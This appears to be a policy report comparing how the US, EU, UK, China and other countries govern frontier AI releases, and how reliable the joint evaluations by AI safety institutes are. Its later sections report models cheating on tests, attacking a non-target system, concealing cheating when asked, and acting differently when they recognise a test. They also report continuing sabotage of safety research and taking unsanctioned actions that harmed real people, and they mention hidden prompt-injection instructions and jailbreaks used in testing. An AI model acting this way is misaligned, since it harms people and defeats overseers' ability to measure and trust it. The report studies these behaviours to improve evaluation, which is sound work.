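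A White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October. There are sound reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, but they do not obviously justify withholding who has to do what and by when.

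#### Is it a licence?

Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because the order cites no statute that would allow it, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls instead of relying on the order. Congress had granted this power over sending technology abroad long before. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because an online service cannot easily tell which users are foreign. Anthropic restored access to the models on 1 July.

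OpenAI was next to restrict a release. It had planned a general launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI explained that officials had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that GPT-5.6 showed Anthropic had not been a special case. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view of Trump's order, as its author had predicted when the order was signed.

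Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, has made the argument at greatest length. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. He argues that the steps together amount to licensing because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. His later article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

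He is right that OpenAI changed a launch because officials asked. But the evidence he gives does not support his claim that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests. The action against Anthropic came seven weeks before the framework existed, so it cannot have been a penalty for staying out of the framework. No developer in either episode refused a request and released its model anyway, so it is still unclear how voluntary the system is. Developers have good reason not to try this after seeing a competitor lose its two best models for almost three weeks.

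The American process lacks some of the safeguards of ordinary licensing, which comes with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reported. Conner worries that a president could use such a system to favour one company or political party. He wants Congress to replace it with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. That would be closer to an ordinary licence than anything now in force, and arguably easier on developers.

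#### California and New York

State law requires paperwork from developers but gives no official the power to approve or block a release. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

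Before or at release, SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluators or prescribe any particular test. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses only internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The EU could fine a company just over the $500 million threshold about 15 times as much.

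The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The federal government could still challenge both RAISE and SB 53, as Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

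### The United Kingdom

Britain arguably has the most experienced testers and gives them the least legal backing. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that UK AISI judged a serious risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI should be regulated at the point of use and referred to powers in sector-specific laws. Those laws can stop a hospital from using a model, but it is much harder to see how they would stop a company from launching one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body co-ordinates the many regulators involved.

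Even the list of models tested is partly secret. Asked another question that month, about access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan said the government gives no running commentary on testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model without a published British result passed, failed or was never sent to the institute.

Ministers defend the arrangement by pointing to its results. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* records a government answer that UK AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment. The fixes to GPT-5 in 2025 support that. The peer's complaint about Fable 5 suggests otherwise, though the minister who replied confirmed only that the institute had tested the models before launch. The two cases are compatible, because a developer will often fix a vulnerability it is told about if the fix is easy, but may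 not if the fix would take months.

Pressure for legislation grew over the summer, when AI agents acted beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models can be relied on to finish had been getting twice as long every five months, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

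In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the British system. Several concern release directly. No law defines how much risk is acceptable. UK AISI has no statutory right to see a model, and developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before launch or have it independently verified. If the institute and the company disagree about a model, no authority can restrict or halt it. The MPs also found too few controls on models that companies use internally before release, and too few safeguards for "irreversible release", which for an open-weight model happens when the weights go online.

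The committee wants laws to fill each gap and a general duty on developers to prevent harm, and it insists that government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It also acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could keep a closed model off the British market, much as the US kept Fable 5 from foreigners, but it could not stop British criminals from downloading weights published in Hangzhou or San Francisco. A legal right of access to models may also reduce goodwill. Developers give UK AISI deep access because they find its tests useful, and a developer that had to hand over a model might provide only what the law required. That is a reason to draft the power carefully rather than abandon it, since the present system already fails if a developer refuses access.

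### China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India

China has the clearest requirement of these jurisdictions for regulatory clearance before launch, but it applies to services, not models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require anyone who offers the public a service able to shape opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. In practice, regulators review the filing before the service opens. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could build a very dangerous model without being subject to them.

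A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, sets out the details of the test. It lists 31 risks and requires the company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Most of the listed risks are content risks, such as subversion, discrimination, privacy breaches and copyright infringement. China has since turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, though a company preparing a filing has little reason to ignore it. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document updated to version 2.0 in September 2025, covers dangers closer to those that UK AISI tests for, including loss of control and help with weapons.

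South Korea's binding AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to set up a system for handling safety incidents, and to report the results to the science ministry. The decree under the Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds conditions, such as a potentially serious effect on people's lives or rights. The ministry can investigate and order a company to end a breach. This power matters more than the fines, which are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), too little to deter a frontier developer. The government also promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines.

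Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies must co-operate with government policy, and the state can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but there are no penalties. The substantive expectations are in guidance, namely the government's AI Guidelines for Business and the Japanese AI Safety Institute's manuals on evaluation and red-teaming. The guidelines draw on a code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. According to that code, developers of advanced AI should test before and during deployment and use independent testers as well as their own.

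Singapore takes the same approach, with model governance frameworks for generative AI (2024) and AI agents (2026) and voluntary testing tools. On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Developers protested, and two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that asked for labels instead. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend relying on existing law rather than a new AI statute. India has binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, but they do not govern whether a developer may release a model.

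These countries are not unusual. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's survey had reasonably stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling deployment.

### One model released everywhere

Suppose that a Californian company with $10 billion in revenue trains a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the model turns out to be good at hacking. The company wants to give it to trusted partners on 15 February 2027 and to the public in every one of these places on 1 March. (American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not in fact offer their models in mainland China.)

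The company must first notify the EU, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Training reaches that point when it is one-thirtieth complete. If the US government wants its full 30 days, it needs the model by 16 January, and UK AISI would like it at about the same time. The Code's framework is due by 15 February, two weeks before the public launch. But if one of the trusted partners is a European bank, the preview may count as placing the model on the EU market, which would move the deadline to 1 February. Meanwhile, the company has to assess and file its Chinese service and prepare a submission for the ministry in Seoul.

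Much of this work is duplicated. The EU, California and New York each require a framework with thresholds and planned responses, and a careful company could write one document for all three. It would need an extra chapter for the EU, because harmful manipulation is on the Code's list but outside California's definition of catastrophe. The risk assessments behind the EU's confidential report, the two states' public reports and the Korean submission would also overlap heavily. The most wasteful duplication is in cyber testing. The company tests the model's hacking ability for its own framework, federal agencies test it on a classified benchmark, and UK AISI tests it on simulated networks. None of the three has to accept another's result. Some repetition is worthwhile because a second team may catch what the first missed, but only if the teams can share their findings.

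These duties can conflict over the classified benchmark, which may be the best evidence of how well the model can hack. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". If an agency shares its assessment, the company may hold a result that it cannot lawfully show to the AI Office, which can fine the company for supplying incomplete information. Otherwise, the company has to assure the AI Office that the risk is acceptable without knowing what its own government found. SB 53 avoids a similar conflict in California by letting developers redact their public reports for national security, which leaves the public with less information.

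Export controls would create a sharper conflict. Suppose the model launches on 1 March and on 4 March the Commerce Department bars foreigners from using it, as it did with Fable 5. The Commission may want to evaluate a model that Europeans used for three days, but American law could forbid the access that European law lets the Commission demand. UK AISI would have the same problem, and no law lets it demand access.

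China's rules conflict with the others in a different way. The Interim Measures require output to uphold "core socialist values", so the company would have to train or filter its Chinese version accordingly. Because that version would differ somewhat from the one British and American testers examined, their results would not automatically apply to it, and Chinese test results would not automatically apply to the version sold in Paris.

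On 20 February UK AISI finds a universal jailbreak, and the company estimates that a proper fix will take two months. The finding belongs in the company's report to the EU AI Office, but that report isn't due until launch day. California's law requires the company to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require it to wait for them. The South Korean and Japanese governments may never learn of the finding. The US government could ask for a delay and would probably get one. Otherwise the company decides whether to delay, under a framework it wrote. If it were publishing the weights, it could not undo the release.

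## Do the tests agree with one another and measure what they claim to?

A test is *reliable* if another team that repeats it gets the same result, and *valid* if it measures what people wanted to know about the real world. The replica hospital test would be reliable if laboratories in London and Singapore both saw the model break in on four attempts out of ten. It would be valid if that rate were a useful guide to the model's ability to break into real hospitals. Reliability is easier to check, but a reliable test can still be invalid, because two laboratories that copy the same faulty replica will get the same misleading score.

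Most of the public evidence on reliability comes from three joint exercises that the International Network ran between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes wanted to improve their methods and did not try to judge whether any model was safe to release.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | English, with 14 languages on one benchmark | Three public benchmarks | US, UK and Singapore |
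| Safeguards, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Ten | Up to 699 prompts per language | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large | English, Japanese and Korean | 40 hacking tasks and 13,000 prompts | UK |
| Fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, one of them open-weight | Nine | 156 per language | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
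| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two unnamed open-weight models | Not compared | 119 hacking tasks | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

### One model in three laboratories

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They knew that the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but they were studying the testing process. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the teams got different scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, despite using similar methods. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two used the same eight examples. The Americans got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%.

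The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how much room the model had for its reasoning and how the software picked the final answer out of the text. Fixing both raised Singapore's score to 96.2%. About 60% of the mistakes that Singapore had first counted against the model were faults in the test.

The other large gap was deliberate. SQuAD2.0 is a reading-comprehension benchmark in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so it catches models that make one up. Its score, called F1, combines precision (*P*, how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (*R*, how much of the correct answer the model gives):

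F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans asked the model to reason first, spent longer on the wording of the prompt, and got 82.7. No team had made a mistake, but the British figure is arguably closer to what a casual user would see, and the American one to what the model can do. The teams closed the gap on the maths problems by comparing code, but that could not close this one, because they would first have had to agree on how hard a tester should try to get the best performance from the model.

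The Americans also ran a general-knowledge benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, so the test itself may have caused some of the difference.

### Ten languages and an automated grader

By February 2025 the Network had started agreeing on test settings in advance. In the cybersecurity part of that month's exercise, the UK gave Mistral Large ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 100 messages, and members used the same software to examine the transcripts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this consistency sped up the review, but it does not publish the cybersecurity scores.

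The larger part of the exercise tested whether safeguards hold outside English. Singapore put prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks to two open-weight models, and people from the participating institutes judged whether each response was acceptable. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that on average 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, without saying which model was which. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of English. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. For at least one of the models, only about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages.

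Small differences between languages mean little, since the results come from one run per language and most languages had few graders. The automated grader, a third AI model that judged the same responses, was even less reliable. In six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human graders more than 5% of the time, with a maximum of almost 19%. Errors that large can mask a real 10% gap between languages or produce a false one. When the graders disagreed, it was usually because the AI grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it went on to help.

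Some disagreements came from differences in local law and customs rather than the grader's skill. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The prompt therefore tests respect for copyright only in countries where the poem is still protected. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, likewise says that whether an answer about weapons or hacking is dangerous depends partly on local infrastructure and on who the attackers are.

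### What changes an agent's score?

The July 2025 exercise moved from testing conversation to testing agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. In the part on fraud and data leaks, some requests were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction, or were so vague that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data moved.

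The agents passed far fewer tasks than the chat models had in February, averaging about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. These failures include incompetence as well as harm. On the vague tasks, an agent that could not work its tools failed, just like one that leaked a password. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong because the agent could not carry them out. Because the score mixes safety with competence, a more capable model could score higher without being any more careful. Seah and colleagues therefore suggest reporting each kind of task separately.

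Grading also became harder. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports an average disagreement with human graders of about 23% for one AI grader and 28% for the other. In most languages, the AI graders were too lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders counted this partial compliance as a failure, while some AI graders let it pass.

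In the cybersecurity part, the institutes started from shared settings and changed one setting at a time. They gave two models, E and F, ten attempts at every task in two public benchmarks. The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded on 67.5% of attempts at Intercode but about 10% at Cybench, which contains professional-level hacking tasks. An institute that reported only one of these figures could make Model E look capable or nearly harmless, depending on the benchmark.

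Other changes had less effect than the institutes had expected. Rewording the prompt made no significant difference overall, though Model E's score on Intercode fell by about five points. Removing the tool for running Python code did not significantly lower success rates either, because the models ran it in other ways. But doing so took many more tokens. Token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Under a tight token limit, the models might have failed many more tasks without the tool.

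The token limit hardly affected the results. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, because the model was mostly repeating itself. Later models use their tokens better, and GPT-5.5 was still improving at limits many times higher, so a limit that was high enough in July 2025 could badly understate the abilities of a model released in 2026. UK AISI recommends using a comparable model before each test to find the point where extra tokens bring diminishing returns.

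Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, affected only one of the two models. In the full report, Seah and colleagues say that Model E got worse as the temperature rose, but UK AISI's summary of the same exercise says it was Model F. The detailed results support the full report. They also suggest that raising the temperature had less effect on Model F because its other settings excluded unlikely tokens. Two laboratories that report the same temperature may therefore have run different tests if their other settings differed.

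Repeated attempts were essential because results varied between them. Model F solved some tasks on certain attempts but not others, and these made up 57% of the Intercode tasks. The figure for Model E was 49%. A laboratory that ran each task only once would therefore get a different list of solved tasks if it repeated the test, though uncertainty about the overall success rate shrank little after five attempts.

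Some of the tasks were broken. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. One set of instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. In another task, the agent could not download a file that an ordinary web browser could reach, and both models failed all ten times. A second laboratory with the same setup would also have recorded zero successes, so it matters that the institutes read the transcripts and did not stop once their scores agreed.

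The pilot remains the clearest public comparison of scores from different institutes, since the later exercises mostly compared languages and settings. All three exercises used models much weaker than those of late 2026 and relied mainly on public benchmarks. They show which mistakes to look for, but not how closely two institutes would agree about a new frontier model if each tested it on its own secret tasks.

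### What the institutes have agreed

In February 2026 UK AISI published eight areas of consensus among the Network's members. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and match their elicitation effort to the test's purpose. They should check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts, and report each evaluation separately. They should also state the uncertainty, account for different languages and cultures, and write headline findings that policymakers can understand. These recommendations are unlikely to be controversial, but a tester could follow all of them and still choose the wrong benchmark.

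Members disagreed about risk models, publication and the testing of whole systems. They also had not settled what to prioritise when time and money run short, or how much freedom a standard report template should allow.

Individual institutes have since proposed answers, which do not bind the others. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details such as weapons data and jailbreak methods. According to UK AISI, the French institute advises evaluators to first identify the decision a result will inform, then start with light tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more testing of complete applications, because those are what people use.

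The July 2026 international guidance turns part of the consensus into instructions. It is based on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment until 31 March 2026. The guidance still cites that draft, which was open to revision.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants every model scored in the same way, but it lets testers adapt the prompt to each model when they want to find the best that model can do. Following this advice would probably have exposed what went wrong with the maths problems in the pilot, but it would not have changed the nine-point gap in reading comprehension.

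The guidance is also awkward to apply to small benchmarks. Reporting results from 20 to 30% of Cybench's 40 tasks would leave 8 to 12 tasks, too few to distinguish models of similar ability. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. It does not say whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice, or which steps a tester with little money should keep.

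The guidance still does not cover agentic tests or the interpretation of results. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and externally valid, meaning that the results hold outside the test.

### Hidden ability and leaked questions

Even with good prompts and working tools, a tester can underestimate a model because of how the hosting company runs it. Hosts sometimes run a compressed version of the model or reduce how much text it can consider, and testers may not be able to detect either change from the total score. The Network advises testers to run a few test items first and compare the results with the developer's published scores.

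Comparing scores with the developer's is a sensible way to catch a faulty setup, but it is biased. A tester whose score is lower than the developer's will look for a bug, while one whose score matches will probably stop. If both have elicited the model badly, their scores can match and still understate what it can do. The exercises suggest stronger checks, such as trying several settings on a few representative tasks, raising the token limit until extra tokens stop helping, and confirming that every task has a solution.

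Leaked questions usually distort a score in the opposite direction. If a benchmark's questions end up in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers and score higher than it would on new problems. This is called *contamination*. Evaluators can reduce it and improve the test's validity by keeping questions or answers private. But other laboratories then cannot repeat the test, which makes its reliability harder to check.

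One way round this is for a single institution to keep the questions and let others submit their models. NIST launched such a programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in summer 2026. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that it runs models on blind datasets, beginning with image analysis in three fields, one of them quantum science. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that participation is voluntary, and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the programme has few datasets so far. AITE did not begin with dangerous capabilities, but the same arrangement could be used to test for them if developers trusted the host with their models and everyone else trusted it with the questions.

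### When the model cheats

UK AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution and attacking a computer that was not the target. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

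More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so UK AISI concluded that a developer's training methods have a large influence on cheating. That is mildly encouraging, since developers can change how they train.

A model that cheats successfully gets credit for a task it did not solve, so its score overstates the ability the test was meant to measure. In a hacking test, however, a model that cheats by breaking into the scoring software has still shown some hacking ability. Evaluators should therefore fail it on the task and report the break-in as a separate finding.

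When asked whether they had cheated, models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating. UK AISI therefore has another AI model flag suspicious attempts, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes any capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. But reading transcripts is slow, and testers may have only days before a release. UK AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

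The Network's guidance recommends cutting off internet access unless a test needs it. UK AISI used to allow access in its cyber tests because real attackers have it, but an incident in July 2026 showed the dangers of doing so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs of a capture-the-flag task, with the company's usual cyber safeguards switched off.

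UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered how it designs them, and could resume most of its work by 1 October. The new setup is safer and leaves less room for cheating, but it may resemble a real attack less closely, so lower scores after the change would not necessarily mean that the newer models were weaker.

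### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when a task looks like a test than it would in ordinary use. This matters more for a propensity evaluation than for a maths benchmark. In the English-language tests of the July 2025 exercise, one model appeared to notice at least twice that its surroundings were simulated, and the other at least five times. One agent invented a false identity and used it in an official application, as instructed, and then recommended using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

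UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model sticks to its intended goals when it has the chance to do something else.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The two figures measure different things. UK AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and counted transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to affect a real choice. A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still act as it would have otherwise.

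Even so, a rate of 96% leaves little evidence about how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose an institute runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no bad behaviour, but the model considers the possibility of a test in 960 of them. The remaining 40 clean results are compatible with a model that misbehaves up to about 7% of the time when it is unsuspecting. If all 1,000 had counted, that limit would have been about 0.3%. Some of the 40 may not count either, because, as the Network's guidance points out, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

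Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and this affects tests that governments already use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. In a later round, UK AISI found no model that began sabotage unprompted. It also ran "continuation" tests, which check whether a model carries on with sabotage that is already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. The Opus 4.7 result is reassuring if the model would behave the same way in real use, but UK AISI warned that models are becoming more aware of evaluations.

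Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. A model may well be good only because it suspects that someone is watching, but that suspicion is a poor excuse for attacking people who might be real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar patterns. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated.

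Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. More realistic tasks and tools would help to settle such disputes, and the Network asks evaluators to report both a model's score and any such awareness it expresses. Cheema wants Anthropic also to estimate how much the awareness changes behaviour, and in which direction. If it made no difference to how a model acted, a figure of 96% would matter much less.

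## Can one country's institute serve as the reference for others?

When the American, British and Singaporean institutes got different scores on the same maths problems in 2024, they had no agreed answer to check against, so they compared code until they found the fault. In older fields of measurement, a laboratory in that position would turn to a reference. From 1889 to 2019 the reference for mass was a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris, and countries sent their own official kilograms there for comparison. Nobody could prove that the cylinder had gained or lost mass, because its mass was the definition of the kilogram. Over a century its official copies drifted from it by around 50 micrograms. Measurement institutes then agreed on a definition based on a constant of physics, which any well-equipped laboratory can put into practice.

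A reference laboratory documents its method in enough detail for outsiders to follow it, and gives the uncertainty of each result. Other laboratories can repeat its measurements, and regularly do. Nobody with a stake in the results controls the laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, covers most of this. The laboratory also needs to be stable, because a reference that may lose its equipment or funding next year is of little use. Under a 1999 agreement, national measurement institutes that satisfy one another on these points accept each other's calibration certificates. The agreement relies on regular exercises in which several institutes measure the same thing.

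Frontier AI is a harder case. The thing to be measured changes every few months, and a company usually decides who may measure it.

### Four candidates

The American centre, CAISI, has the strongest credentials. It is part of NIST, which also maintains the US standards for mass and time, and NIST's drafts on benchmarks, statistics and uplift studies are unusually careful about method. CAISI also has broad access to models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that it had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

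The problem with using CAISI as a reference is impartiality. Its mission includes shielding American technology from foreign regulation and securing American dominance of international standards, which fits poorly with the role of a neutral laboratory. It has also published scores and intervals for China's Kimi K3 but not for GPT-5.5. And no foreign laboratory can repeat its classified hacking benchmark, the American test that bears most directly on a release.

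The EU AI Office does best on continuity, because the law gives it access to models. But it has been able to demand that access only since August 2026, and its unit for the riskiest models is small. It is also the regulator, so developers may volunteer less to it than to a tester that can't fine them. The Code of Practice requires reproducible tests but doesn't prescribe a set of them.

Singapore's institute published its own worst score on the maths problems and explained the reason for it, as a reference laboratory should. It has also led the Network's work on testing in different languages. But that work has mostly covered models that anyone could download, so it is little evidence of how the institute would handle an unreleased one.

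UK AISI has more experience with unreleased models than the EU or Singapore, and its tools are the easiest to borrow. It is weaker on access and, to a lesser degree, on impartiality, because it is part of a government department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. None of the four meets every condition, but a country could still use each as a reference for different parts of its testing. It could take its statistical methods from NIST, its multilingual tests from Singapore and its simulated networks from UK AISI.

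### Why borrow from London?

Britain has wanted this role from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the institute's purpose as laying the foundations for "technically grounded international governance", and a year later UK AISI listed a set of global standards among its three lines of work. Its aims have since become more modest. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, UK AISI says it hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not wish to impose requirements on developers.

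The best argument for relying on one country's institute is that few people can do this work. Testers have to build realistic simulated networks and then, sometimes within days, get the best possible performance from a model nobody has used before. UK AISI hired some of these people from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories when it started. A government institute can also use secret information about how real attackers operate, and UK AISI named this in 2024 as a particular strength of state testers. Most countries could not assemble such a team for what they would be willing to pay.

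They can, however, download much of what the team has built. In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Testers use it to set up a task with several steps, run the task on different models, score the results and keep a full log. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. UK AISI reports that Apollo Research gave up its own software after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, add that several other national institutes use Inspect, including the American one.

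UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026 and invites organisations to use it as a plan for "building their own AISI". The playbook explains how to isolate untrusted code, track and pay for calls to developers' models, give researchers machines to work on, and run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. A new institute would otherwise have to work these things out for itself.

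Developers would also benefit from having one institute do the testing. UK AISI's standard test takes a week or two of manual work. If all ten members of the International Network ran a test of that length before a release, one after another, the developer would wait ten to twenty weeks. Running the tests at the same time would avoid that delay, but ten institutes would then have access to a version of the model with its refusals removed, which would give a hostile state more places to try to steal it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, has said that even the AI companies lack the security to stop such a state from stealing their models.

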